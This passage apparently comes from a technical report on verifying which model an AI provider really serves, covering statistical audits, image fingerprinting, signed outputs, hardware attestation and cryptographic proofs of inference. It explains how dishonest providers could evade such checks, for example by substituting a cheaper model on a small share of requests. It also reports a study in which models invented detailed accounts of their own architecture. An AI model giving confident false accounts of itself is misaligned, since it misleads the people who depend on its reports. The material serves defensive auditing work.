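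Cai and colleagues compared the main kinds of audit against providers that try to avoid detection. Asking a model for its name doesn't reveal a smaller or older version, and it is no better than their text classifiers at recognising a compressed copy. Benchmark scores mean little if the provider can recognise the benchmark. The MMD test withstood some evasions but was vulnerable to others. Checks on log probabilities (how likely the model was to produce each word) gave stronger guarantees, but an endpoint may return only text. Cai and colleagues saw trusted hardware as the fallback for the hardest case, in which a provider substitutes a small share of answers at random.

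### Why partial substitution is hard to detect

Suppose an auditor gives every answer a score, such as how improbable it is under the trusted copy. The real model's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the substitute's scores are 1 higher on average. If the provider uses the substitute for a share *s* of requests, the endpoint's average score rises by only *s*. Chance moves the average of *N* answers up or down by about 1/√*N*. To catch the provider about 90% of the time with 5% false alarms, the rise has to be roughly three times that size:

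*s* ≥ 3/√*N*, which means *N* ≥ 9/*s*².

An auditor needs nine answers to detect a substituted model if the provider uses it for every request. If the provider uses it for 10% of requests, she needs 900 answers, and at 1% she needs 90,000. The endpoint may well change for some other reason before she has collected that many.

The MMD is a squared measure, so it has the same problem. In the colour example, a 10% share reduces it from 0.08 to 0.0008. The random error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to the number of answers, so she again needs about 100 times as many.

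An auditor needs fewer answers if some of the substitute's answers are telltale, meaning that the real model almost never gives them. Suppose the substitute produces a share *s* of the endpoint's answers, and half of those are telltale. Each answer from the endpoint then has a chance of *s*/2 of revealing the substitution, and the chance of seeing no telltale in *N* answers is (1 − *s*/2)^*N*. For a 95% chance of catching the provider, the auditor needs about 6/*s* answers, which is six for full substitution, 60 for a 10% share and 600 for 1%. This is why the IRIS audit of Zhang and colleagues needs so few queries when two models differ enough.

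A single telltale raises the alarm, so the method works only if the real model hardly ever produces one. To keep false alarms below 5% over 600 answers, the real model must produce a telltale in fewer than one in 12,000 answers. An auditor would need tens of thousands of answers from the trusted copy to be confident of that. For this reason, the version of IRIS that Zhang and colleagues recommend compares how often the telltales occur, and the number of queries it needs again grows as 1/*s*².

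Closely related models may have fingerprints too similar to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues tried 272 combinations of advertised model and substitute, and excluded 54 from their main results for this reason. Many of the excluded combinations paired related models, such as two from the Qwen3 family. A provider that wants to save money without being noticed has good reason to substitute a cheaper relative, so the results for the remaining 218 combinations probably overstate somewhat how well the method works in the cases that matter most.

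### Allowing for the habits of honest providers

Honest providers run the same model with different temperatures (which control how varied the answers are), repetition penalties and system prompts, and they usually don't document these choices. An auditor who compares an endpoint with a single reference setup may therefore wrongly accuse an honest provider of running a different model. If she raises her threshold to allow for all the honest setups, she may no longer catch dishonest providers.

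Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from a difference in how the two kinds of change affect a batch of answers. A provider's settings shift all the answers together. Partial substitution instead adds a few answers that are odd individually, while the rest stay as they were. Their audit has four steps:

1. Send 200 ordinary prompts to the endpoint, once each. Run each answer through a trusted copy and compute how surprising its words are, where the surprise of a word is minus the logarithm of its probability. Subtract the surprise that the trusted copy's own answers would have on average, and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's score.
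2. Repeat the calculation for different temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80, and keep the one at which the 200 scores add up to nearly zero. This removes most of the shift that the provider's settings cause.
3. Count the answers that still score above 3.
4. Compare the count with a threshold. To set it, run the model locally in each of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, find the count that honest answers exceed only 5% of the time in each, and take the largest.

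In the four experiments, the thresholds came to between five and eight odd answers out of 200.

Mei and colleagues required a false-alarm rate of at most 10% at every honest endpoint, rather than on average. They tested 26 endpoints that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The highest rate was 6.9%, and most were below 1%. To test detection, they mixed real answers from substitute models into answers from the trusted copy. When substitutes supplied 10% of the answers, the audit caught at least 69% of the cheating endpoints in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type, with a median of 99%. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

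The results for Qwen3.8-27B depend heavily on the substitute model. All figures are for 200 requests with 10% of the answers substituted.

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Caught, short answers | Caught, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
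| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

Qwen3.6-27B is the previous release of the advertised model. Doubling the requests to 400 raised the 33% to 62%, but didn't help with the developer's own version on long answers. Even when that version wrote a quarter of the answers, the audit caught it no more than 7% of the time. A provider that failed to upgrade some of its machines could go unnoticed.

With the same allowance for honest setups and the same number of requests, the MMD test and Zhu and colleagues' test caught none of the main substitutes at a 10% share. Mei and colleagues adapted both tests themselves, and in the main comparison they gave the MMD test only two answers per prompt, while Gao and colleagues had used ten. When Mei and colleagues tried ten answers per prompt on two of the substitutes, the MMD test still caught neither, even at a 25% share, so the adaptation is probably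 not the main reason for the failure.

The low false-alarm rate depends on listing the right configurations. Some providers apply a penalty that discourages the model from repeating itself. When Mei and colleagues left these penalties off the list, the audit flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 26.9% of the time. They knew to include them partly because they had studied that endpoint before. Another common setting missing from the list could cause false alarms in the same way. They also could not confirm that the 26 endpoints were honest. They relied on the providers' documentation and a short test of whether each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting. They separately analysed endpoints that used 4-bit weights, ignored the temperature or documented a system prompt of their own.

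One endpoint adds its own system prompt, and the audit flagged it 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on long ones. These are false alarms if the customer doesn't count a system prompt as part of the model she approved. Conversely, the audit's list of legitimate configurations includes compressed weights, so a customer who regards a compressed copy as unvetted can't rely on the audit to find one.

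### Models that nobody outside can run

An outside auditor can't run a closed model such as GPT-5 on her own hardware, so she can't use the tests of Zhu and Mei, which need the weights. An MMD test needs only answers, which she can collect from the company's own endpoint and compare with a reseller's. Gao and colleagues included five closed OpenAI models in a comparison of 13 models, and their test distinguished every pair except some within the Llama family.

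An auditor can also train a classifier on answers from many known models and use it to estimate which one an endpoint runs. For IRIS, Zhang and colleagues ask for random digits or coin flips, because these questions have no correct answer and each model has its own biases when producing random sequences. They convert each answer into 179 numbers, such as how often each digit appears and how long the runs of repeats are, and the classifier estimates the probability that each known model wrote it. Among 17 commercial and open models, the classifier named the right one 68% of the time from one answer and 98% of the time from the combined evidence of 32 answers.

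A classifier can detect a substitute model that was missing from its training data. When Zhang and colleagues left the substitute out of the training data, the rate at which IRIS detected a substitute supplying 30% of the answers fell only from 85% to 78%. IRIS could no longer identify the substitute, though, and could give only a minimum for its share of the answers.

The training answers must be labelled with the correct model. Zhang and colleagues collected theirs through OpenRouter, which is itself a gateway, so any model mislabelled there would also have been mislabelled in their reference data. Collecting answers from each company's own endpoint avoids this problem, but the auditor still learns only whether a reseller serves the company's current model. If the company replaces a model under the same name, the reseller and the official endpoint change together, and the comparison misses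 the change. To detect it, the auditor would need answers saved from an earlier date. She also has to retrain the classifier whenever a company updates a model, or honest resellers will start to fail the test.

A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because, as Zhang and colleagues note, other researchers have tuned weaker models to pass fingerprint checks.

### Enrolling a certified image generator

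For images, an auditor can train a detector to recognise the certified generator's output while the provider is still cooperating. This step, called enrolment, requires a large number of images from the generator. Afterwards she can check individual images without access to the generator. The provider has to be honest during enrolment, since otherwise the detector learns to recognise the wrong generator.

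In *AuthPrint*, Yao and Juarez (2025) have the auditor secretly choose a set of pixel positions and train a neural network to reproduce the values at those positions from the image. Pixels in a generated image depend on one another in ways that differ between generators, so the network is accurate on the certified generator's images and makes larger errors on others. They set the error threshold so that 95% of genuine images passed. For StyleGAN2, tested on faces and cats, no images from substitute models passed when a suitable number of secret pixels was used, although the substitutes differed from the certified model only in how much training data they used or how they used it.

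AuthPrint's results for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, depended heavily on the prompts. When every image came from one detailed prompt about a Japanese café, fewer than 5% of images from earlier versions passed as version 2.1 images. With a varied collection of prompts, more than 80% passed. AuthPrint could therefore suit a business that uses one prompt repeatedly, perhaps for product photos, but it can't audit a general image service.

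*FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) mostly overcomes this problem. It cuts an image into square patches, filters out most of the visible content to leave fine noise, scores each patch, and averages the scores of the most suspicious patches. Yao and Juarez train the detector only on images from the certified generator, some of which they alter slightly and label as violations. They set the threshold so that 1% of genuine images fail. With varied prompts from the collection that had defeated AuthPrint, FARE caught 92.6% of the images from other versions of Stable Diffusion. Its lowest detection rate among these versions was 85.9%, when version 1.5 replaced version 1.4. It caught over 99% of images from other families of generators.

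A false-alarm rate of 1% is high for a busy service, because every 10,000 genuine images would produce 100 false alarms. Lowering the rate to 0.1% reduced detection between versions of Stable Diffusion to 62.4%, but averaging the scores of five images from the same generator raised detection to 98.3%. That gain doesn't carry over directly to a provider that mixes certified and substitute images, because mixing would weaken the average.

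FARE also caught many cheaper ways of running the same generator. Stable Diffusion refines an image in a series of steps, and skipping steps saves computing time. When the number of steps was cut from 20 to 5, FARE caught the change 98.3% of the time, compared with 80.9% for a cut to 10. For 4-bit and 6-bit compression, the rates were 98.3% and 86.4%. Yao and Juarez did not test 8-bit compression, which they call a common default, so a provider that uses it might well go undetected.

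The strictness that makes FARE sensitive can also make it reject genuine images. During training, Yao and Juarez label blurred, resized and recompressed images as violations, even though the certified generator made the originals. A genuine image may therefore fail if a website recompresses it on upload. An auditor should check the file as it left the provider's API, or agree at enrolment on what processing to allow.

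### What secret, changing questions can repair

If the auditor keeps her questions secret and replaces them after use, the provider can't prepare stored answers or tune a substitute model to pass. The questions also have to look like ordinary customer requests. Requests for random digits reveal a lot about a model, but few customers make them, and Tian's simple filter caught nearly all the test questions it was trained to find. Zhu and colleagues took their questions from real conversations, and the auditor asks each one only once. Such questions reveal less per answer but are much harder to detect.

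A provider may recognise an auditor by her account or by how she uses the service, even if she asks ordinary questions. She should send her questions from accounts that look like any other customer's, at different times of day, and at different points in long conversations, since a reseller may switch models only after the first few turns. If the provider can't distinguish her requests from other people's, it can't single her out for better service. The share of substituted answers she receives is then a fair estimate of the share customers receive.

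Keeping the test questions secret doesn't reduce the number of answers an auditor needs. A provider that switches models on a random 1% of requests doesn't need to recognise a test, and a test that compares averages still needs 90,000 answers to detect the substitution under the assumptions above. New questions don't make two closely related models much easier to distinguish unless the auditor happens to find a subject on which they differ. They also don't show whether an unusual setting is a legitimate choice.

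Even a perfect audit of a text endpoint measures only how often another model answered over a period. If the clinic learns that another model wrote a tenth of its vendor's answers in June, that model probably wrote about 100 of the clinic's 1,000 June reports, but the clinic doesn't know which ones.

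## Binding each output to a model, a request and a time

Statistical tests describe how an endpoint behaved over a period. To learn whether version 3 wrote a specific report, the clinic needs evidence that comes with the report. The vendor can supply a signature, which takes almost no compute, or a proof of the computation, which takes much more. An attacker can replay either one if it contains nothing that distinguishes this request from others.

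### Building the signature step by step

Suppose the clinic reaches the vendor through a reseller. The vendor is honest for now and signs everything its models write. The reseller doesn't have the vendor's secret key, but it handles every request and answer and can keep copies. What it can get away with depends on what the signature covers:

1. Output only. The reseller can't edit a report or invent one. But it can give the same signed "no suspicious lesion" to every patient.
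2. Output and model hash. The vendor also sells a cheap screening model and signs its reports too. The reseller can no longer buy a cheap report and deliver it as version 3's, because the clinic compares the hash with the one it recorded at approval. A real version 3 report from last year still passes.
3. Output, model hash and time. The clinic rejects any signature more than five minutes old, so last year's report fails. The reseller can still swap the reports of two patients whose scans arrived within the same five minutes.
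4. The same, plus a digest of the request. The vendor hashes the images and instructions it received, and the clinic compares the result with a hash of what it sent. Another patient's report no longer matches. But if a radiologist doubts a report and sends the same scan again two minutes later, the reseller can return the first answer and keep the fee. She would take the agreement as confirmation.
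5. The same, plus a nonce. The clinic sends a fresh random number alongside each request. The stored answer has the first request's number, so it fails.

The formula that Nagaraj gives for signing every output in production stops at the third step:

Sign(output, model hash, time)

Nagaraj wrote it for a validator who wants to know whether a firm is running the model it reported. That validator has little reason to care which customer's question an output answered. The clinic does care, so it needs the longer version:

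Sign(output, model hash, request digest, nonce, time)

The model hash should cover everything that the clinic listed as material when it approved the tool, including the system prompt.

The clinic hardly needs a timestamp if it uses a nonce, because a signature over a number it chose a second ago can't be older than that. The timestamp is more useful to people who see the report later, such as a judge or an insurer, because they didn't choose the nonce. They would have to rely on the vendor's clock and on the clinic's copies of the request and the nonce.

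Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, specifies a similar signature for answers sent over the web. It covers the output, the provider's identity, the request digest, the customer's random number, the time and a name for the model. The name is a weak point because a vendor that retrained version 3 could keep signing "version 3" without stating anything false. Flores recommends naming a dated snapshot whose weights don't change, but a hash would be more precise.

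Flores requires the customer to choose the random number. If the provider chose it, the customer couldn't recognise a number left over from an old exchange. The customer's software treats a wrong request digest more leniently, reporting the change but still accepting the answer, because resellers and company gateways often have legitimate reasons to add instructions to a request. The clinic would probably want to be stricter, since an added instruction could make the tool play down doubtful findings.

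A reseller could remove the signature. Email has a similar problem, and Flores borrows its solution, in which the provider announces under its own domain name that it signs everything, so a missing signature counts as a warning. Suppose a reseller sold an expensive model but used a cheap one. Customers would notice a missing signature, the reseller couldn't forge one without the provider's key, and the cheap model's real signature would identify the cheap model. This could expose many of the substitutions that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues looked for in their audit of shadow APIs, but only if the providers signed their models' answers. In August 2026, Flores knew of no provider that did.

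### What a provider's signature leaves open

These checks don't help if the vendor is cheating, because it has the key and can sign a false model hash. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) rejects signed receipts as a defence for this reason.

A signature makes lying riskier for a vendor because the customer keeps proof that the vendor made the claim, and that claim may later contradict other evidence. Nagaraj proposes a test in which a validator sends secret questions whose answers under the declared model are already known. If the signed replies include that model's hash but don't match its answers, the validator has a signed claim from the vendor that the test contradicts.

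This evidence can lose its value over time. A provider may announce that someone has stolen its key, which invalidates signatures made with that key, and outsiders can't tell whether the theft happened or the provider made it up for its own benefit. Flores advises customers to save the result of each check, along with the list of keys that were valid at the time.

### Moving the key into the hardware

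A trusted execution environment changes who can sign. Nagaraj puts the secret key in the isolated part of the processor, where the vendor can't use it directly. A typical arrangement works as follows:

1. When the system starts, it hashes the software and the model as they load.
2. The isolated part creates a signing key. The chip then uses a key from its manufacturer to sign a statement that links the new key to those hashes.
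3. The clinic checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the hashes with the ones it recorded at approval.
4. The isolated part signs each answer, together with the request digest, the nonce and the time.

The vendor can still load another model, but the hashes will differ, and it can't get false hashes signed. Allen and colleagues note that a TEE can also hide inputs, so the vendor might never see the patient's images.

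The hashes cover the model only if the deployment measures the model file as well as the software that starts the machine. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, warns that not every deployment does this. Without that measurement, the clinic would learn that the vendor had started the right program, but not which weights the program had loaded.

The guarantee also depends on Nagaraj's three assumptions about the hardware, the signatures and the delivery of the answer. If the hardware isn't sound and the vendor can extract the key, the vendor can sign for any model, and the clinic must again rely on the vendor's word. Researchers have repeatedly published attacks that break the isolation of such hardware, and some of these attacks recovered attestation keys. Physical access helps an attacker, and the vendor or its hosting company has the machine. According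 to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the stated protection of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. That exclusion matters a lot to a customer who suspects a determined vendor, though it may not matter to one who is worried about a careless reseller.

The clinic's software also has to reject every answer that lacks a signature. A shadow model running outside the isolated part can't get a valid signature, so it is useless to the vendor if customers refuse unsigned answers. But if the clinic accepts unsigned answers with a warning, so that it can keep working during a fault, the vendor can send a tenth of the requests to a cheaper model and blame the missing signatures on technical problems.

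Finally, the answer must not change between signing and reading. Any change to the signed text makes the signature check fail, but a radiologist usually reads a formatted report that the vendor's software produces from that text. If the software drops a sentence about a doubtful finding, the signature on the original answer is still valid. The clinic can check the signature against the words on the screen, or require the vendor to format the report inside the isolated part. Nagaraj also recommends testing the delivered answers with secret questions, because attestation alone can't reveal this kind of change.

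### Binding an agent's outcome to a hardware statement

Sokolov tested part of this scheme on the record of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. Such a record lists what the agent did, who authorised it and the outcome. The agent's own software writes the record, so a signature on it doesn't show which model was running.

The experiment used a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores hashes of what a computer has loaded and signs them on request. The signed statement is called a quote, and it has room for a short piece of extra data. Sokolov filled that space with a hash of the agent's outcome and a fresh nonce. A checking program then compared the quote with values from the approved state of the machine. There were four cases:

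| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved state, fresh nonce | Accepted |
| Different digest in place of the model's | Valid signature, but the state doesn't match |
| Old quote in answer to a new nonce | Rejected as out of date |
| Forged outcome with a real quote | Rejected |

The binding therefore worked as a protocol. The experiment provides no evidence about the security of real hardware, because the TPM was a software emulator. Sokolov used a labelled digest in place of a model file and simulated a change of model by loading a different digest. The agent's record was also synthetic.

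A real TPM signs whatever extra data the software gives it, so the quote doesn't prove that the output came from the model. The customer still has to trust the approved software to pass on only what the model produced.

### Proving the whole computation

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip. The vendor publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them without listing them. With each output, it sends a proof that those weights produce that output from the clinic's request. The clinic can check the proof without having the weights or repeating the calculation. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the clinic learns nothing else about the weights.

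To make the proof, the vendor writes each step of the calculation as an equation between whole numbers and commits to all the intermediate values. Checking the equations one at a time would take about as long as running the model, so the vendor instead shows that a random combination of all their errors is zero. If one equation is off by *e*, the vendor has to multiply this error by a random number *r* that it couldn't know when it made the commitment, and the total is zero only if *r* has one particular value. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws these random numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so an error is extremely unlikely to pass by chance.

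The arithmetic in these proofs wraps around at a large prime number, as a clock does at 12. A false equation can therefore look true, just as 15 and 3 are the same hour on a 12-hour clock. Solberg's prime is a little under 2³¹, and a single sum inside a language model can reach 2²⁹, so the proof system must include limits that keep every value too small to wrap around.

Models normally calculate with rounded fractions, called floating-point numbers, but a proof of this kind applies to a whole-number version of the model. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely token as the usual 16-bit version at 86.3% of positions in a test text. That difference is large enough that the clinic would have to vet the whole-number version separately. It might well pass, since Solberg's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on benchmarks of general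 knowledge and mathematics.

Song objects that customers usually get answers from the floating-point model. If an answer differs from the whole-number version's, even an honest provider can't prove it. Solberg avoids this by serving customers the whole-number version. On one GPU, that version generated text as fast as a common 8-bit version when handling one request, and at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed when handling 32 at once.

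Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype for much larger models. According to Solberg, FlashProve proves answers from a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights but uses about 16 billion for each token. This is probably the largest model with a measured proving speed, although *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) had already described a provable version of a DeepSeek model.

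FlashProve's guarantee is narrower than Sable's. By default, each proof covers only the most likely token to follow a passage of 1,024 tokens. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. It also accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as complete, so a clinic could lose the last line of a report. Solberg's proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and where the model stopped.

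FlashProve hides the weights, while each Sable proof reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. At 1,000 reports a month, the clinic would produce that many in 19 months. Solberg therefore recommends the current version of Sable for auditors of models whose weights are already public.

Both systems take far longer to prove an answer than to produce it. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and cost 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same text, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a similar range, 70 to 95. A few cents is small next to the cost of a radiologist's time, but would add a lot to the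 cost of a casual chatbot answer.

A proof alone doesn't prevent replay, because a true statement about a calculation remains true. Song includes the customer's nonce in the statement the provider must prove. Solberg uses the nonce to determine the model's random choices, so if the model samples at random, a stored answer to the same question would normally fail.

### Proving only a sample

Checking only part of the calculation takes much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the server commits to the weights in advance and to all the internal values of each calculation. The customer then picks one number in the output and asks for the values that fed into it. She checks that combining these values with the approved weights gives that number, then picks one of them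 and repeats the check, working backwards until she reaches the request.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single values at random, but this worked badly because different models often compute similar values in their early layers and diverge mainly in the late ones. A path from the output to the request passes through every layer, including the late ones.

The method can detect a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the approved one's. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 25 texts, and the internal values differed measurably in every layer they examined. They also tried to construct false internal values that would pass the check, and in about 3.5 million path tests they never came close. This is good evidence that the attacks they tried don't work, but other attacks might. A lightly compressed copy may behave too much like the original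 for the guarantee to apply. The customer sees some of the model's internal values, so the method isn't zero-knowledge.

Song's system adds zero-knowledge protection and lets the provider keep its normal floating-point software. The provider records its calculation, commits to it, and proves that randomly chosen parts are correct to within the rounding error of the approved setup. If a share *σ* of the work is wrong, *k* samples all miss it with probability (1 − *σ*)^*k*. When half the work is wrong, 105 samples all miss it with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. A provider could retry until the samples missed the errors, but even 2⁶⁴ attempts would succeed with a probability of less than 1 in 2⁴⁰.

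If a cheaper model answers a whole request, nearly all of the work is wrong, so the proof for that answer fails. The customer can therefore identify the individual answers that came from the substitute, which outside tests can't do.

Song's default settings don't protect against a provider that mixes models within an answer and replaces just under half of the tokens. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof takes about 6.6 times the resources. Song also treats as out of scope a cheat that could avoid about 70% of the work of processing a prompt, with an unknown effect on quality. The stated reason, that this cheat would serve no purpose except to defeat these checks, isn't very reassuring, since a dishonest provider might want to defeat them.

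The table compares full and sampled proofs. It includes zkLLM, a full proof system from 2024 that Anchuri and colleagues ran on the same machine as their own method. The figures for Sable and FlashProve come from Solberg, and those for FlashProve-Next come from Song.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Measured time | GPU | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Whole calculation | 13 billion weights | 388 s (7-billion-weight model) | RTX 3090 | 183 kB |
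| Sable | Whole reply | About 32 billion weights | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve | One token by default | 400.7 billion weights | About 111 tokens of text per second | H100 | 18.8 MB |
| Path sampling | Random paths | 7 billion weights | 5.8 ms to commit | RTX 3090 | About 3.4 MB |
| FlashProve-Next | Random parts | 0.6 billion weights | 450 s | RTX 6000D | 8 MiB |

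The times aren't directly comparable, because the models, hardware and guarantees differ. The clearest comparison is between zkLLM and path sampling, which used the same model and machine. Committing to the calculation was about 67,000 times faster than proving it in full. Song's method is still at an early stage. In the 450-second test, a cheat could pass with a probability of up to about one in a million, and no one has yet proved that the version Song used is zero-knowledge. Song has also run a 4-billion-weight model, but only in a reduced development setting.

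### Running the model again

An auditor who has the weights can recompute an answer, but as Song points out, she also needs the full text that the model received, including any hidden system prompt. If the model samples at random, she may need the seed, a number that determines its random choices. The clinic can't get any of this for a closed model, although it could pay an auditor who has access under a contract with the vendor.

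Even with all of this information, the auditor's answer may differ from an honest vendor's, because computers round numbers as they calculate. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different results for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs break long sums into pieces, and the order in which they add the pieces depends on the software and on how many requests the server is handling together.

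These differences are usually tiny. But when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. An auditor who demanded an exact match would wrongly accuse honest vendors.

One solution is to allow for small differences. Solberg describes TOPLOC, in which the provider hashes features of the model's internal values. An auditor with the model can then check them approximately, and her conclusion is statistical. *DiFR* (2025) offers two such checks. Token-DiFR uses only the answers and the seed, and needs 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to reliably detect a misconfigured model. If the clinic's reports are 300 tokens long, the check needs about 17 to 33 of them, and the result applies to the whole batch. Activation-DiFR also uses the model's internal values but doesn't need the seed, and it can detect even minor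 compression errors from as little as one token. It could therefore check a single report, but the provider would have to supply the extra data.

These methods spare the provider the heavy work of making a proof. The auditor does most of the work instead, because she has to run the model on every text she checks, so only her hardware limits the size of the model.

Another solution is to make the calculation reproducible. *LLM-42* (2026) generates a few tokens with fast software whose results may vary, then recomputes them with a method that always gives the same result. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, replaces the token that differs with the recomputed one, and continues from there. Solberg's whole-number model is reproducible without this extra step. When the calculation is reproducible, an auditor can require an exact match.

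If calculations are reproducible, a customer can also check an output by sending the same request to two providers, which works as long as at least one is honest. Anchuri and colleagues describe how a referee can settle a disagreement between them. The referee compares their results halfway through the calculation. If these match, the error must be in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this on the half with the error finds the first disputed step among a million in about 20 comparisons, and only that step needs recomputing. This doesn't help the clinic if its vendor is the only company with the model.

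### Commercial use and standards in 2026

Hardware attestation is the most practical of these options for customers today. In *Verifiable AI Inference*, dcolley (2026) identifies Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips as the main route. dcolley also describes a Tinfoil product that links the hardware's measurement to a commitment to the model's weights, which addresses Sokolov's concern that a deployment might leave out the model file.

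Cryptographic proofs are also reaching the market. Lagrange Labs reports that its system, DeepProve, has generated over 12 million proofs, but that number doesn't show how large the models were. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed DeepProve on versions of GPT-2, a family of small language models from 2019, with 16 tokens of text and 32 processor threads. A proof took about 104 seconds for the smallest version and 526 seconds for the largest tested. Attestable has launched a competing system, but as of 12 August, noze found no public material that would let outsiders repeat its benchmarks.

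Standards for verifying hardware are further along than standards for verifying a model's answers. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes a general architecture for remote attestation in RFC 9334. A machine produces evidence about its state, a separate verifier compares the evidence with approved values, and the customer acts on the result. The clinic wouldn't have to interpret hardware measurements itself. RFC 9711, a proposed standard published in 2025, defines a common format for the evidence. Sokolov reports that two documents on how to express the verifier's conclusion were still drafts in July 2026.

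Flores's signature for model answers is only one person's proposal to the IETF, dated 7 August 2026, and it expires in February 2027 unless Flores updates it. The proposal relies on a public register of providers' keys, which nobody operates yet. For now, a clinic that wants signed answers has to agree on the format with its vendor and get the vendor's public key directly.

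## False labels, signatures and model names

Hardly any providers sign their models' answers, so people usually judge an artifact's origin by a label, such as a caption, a logo or a model name stored with the file. A forger can attribute the artifact to the wrong source by faking that label.

### Credit, blame and concealment

A forger who credits a trusted source with something it didn't make benefits from that source's reputation. The Doppelganger influence operation imitated news media and published AI-generated articles on look-alike domains, according to *Authenticity Debt and the Synthetic Content Threat Landscape*. Its operators presumably gained readers who would have ignored the same articles on an unknown site. A seller similarly benefits from putting a tested model's name on a report generated by an untested model.

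People who want to damage a source can falsely blame it for harmful content, which sometimes also lets the real author escape responsibility. For example, the group Storm-1516 spread AI deepfakes as "leaked" tapes to interfere with elections. A fake leak can make a real person answer for something they never said or did. An AI company would face the same problem if somebody wrote dangerous medical advice and posted it as an answer from the company's chatbot.

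Hiding the true source helps an author whom readers would distrust or who has broken a rule. The group Spamouflage used language models to write comments for coordinated campaigns, which work only if readers believe each comment is one person's opinion. Another group, CopyCop, rewrote real news articles using a private copy of Llama 3 tuned on politically biased data.

A single label can do several of these things. The contractor who filed a banned model's discharge letters under the approved model's name hid the banned model's role and credited the approved model with its work. If a letter then harmed a patient, the approved model's developer might get the blame.

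Signatures help much more against false credit and false blame than against concealment, because signing in a company's name requires its key, while anyone can leave a signature off. A company accused of producing harmful text can't clear itself by pointing out that the text is unsigned unless it signs everything its models write. Otherwise, it could use the same excuse for a harmful answer that its model really gave.

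### Labels that anyone can write

Whoever posts an image can give it any caption, and a fake screenshot of a chat is no harder to make than a real one. Neither the caption nor the screenshot contains anything that a reader can check with the model's provider.

Programmers often record an AI tool's help in a "co-authored by" line at the end of the note that accompanies a change to the code. Some coding assistants add the line automatically, but whoever submits the change can add, edit or delete it. A developer could use a false line to pass off an unapproved model's code as an approved model's, or to blame an assistant for his own mistake. Signing the change doesn't solve this, because the signature only identifies the person who submitted it.

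Asking the model what it is isn't much more reliable. Its answer depends on its training text and on any name the operator put in the system prompt. An answer that contradicts the seller can be a useful lead, as when Parikh's supposed Llama 4 Maverick endpoint returned the name Gemma 4. An answer that agrees with the seller is very weak evidence, since a dishonest seller can arrange it.

Detail doesn't make such answers more reliable. In *Another Blueprint in the Wall*, Khadangi (2026) questioned six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind about their architecture (how their internal parts fit together). Each model had ten separate sessions of three prompts. In the first prompt, Khadangi described an audience that included children and asked what limited the model's present design and what design it would prefer. The second prompt was a request for technical details, and the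 third was a request for a complete diagram made of text characters. None of the prompts gave the model any new information about how its developer had built it.

All six models produced detailed descriptions, and most of the 60 sessions followed a common outline, with a lasting internal memory, specialist modules, a variable amount of computation and a step for checking results. In one or two of each model's ten sessions, the answer looked like an internal engineering document. GPT-6 Astra's answer included the caveat that it couldn't inspect its full implementation, then specified 128 memory slots and a maximum of 32 rounds of processing. Grok 4.6 produced a 48-block design named "HMR Net". Most of these were presented as designs the models would like to have, but some of Gemini's later wording could pass for a description of the current model.

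Khadangi had no access to the companies' weights or code, so couldn't check whether any of the details were true. Nearly all of the components appear in published research, so the models could have arrived at similar designs without revealing any secrets. Ten matching answers from one model may only reflect a tendency of that model, so they don't count as ten independent confirmations. When Khadangi removed the children from the prompts, the designs varied much more, so the common outline depended partly on how the question was asked. The comparison was qualitative, though, and didn't test which part of the framing mattered.

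Someone can crop a screenshot to show only the diagram, without the caveat on the first page, and present it to readers as a leaked company document.

### How C2PA binds a label to a file

The C2PA media standard makes a label harder to forge by attaching it to the file with a signature. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls the resulting record a manifest. A camera, editing program or AI service creates one as follows:

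1. It lists statements about the file, such as when and how it made the file. For AI output, C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* provides a standard value meaning that a trained model generated the content. The list can also include the prompt and a link to the model's own signed record.
2. It computes a hash of the content and adds the hash to the list, which ties the statements to this file.
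3. It gathers the statements into a claim and signs the claim.
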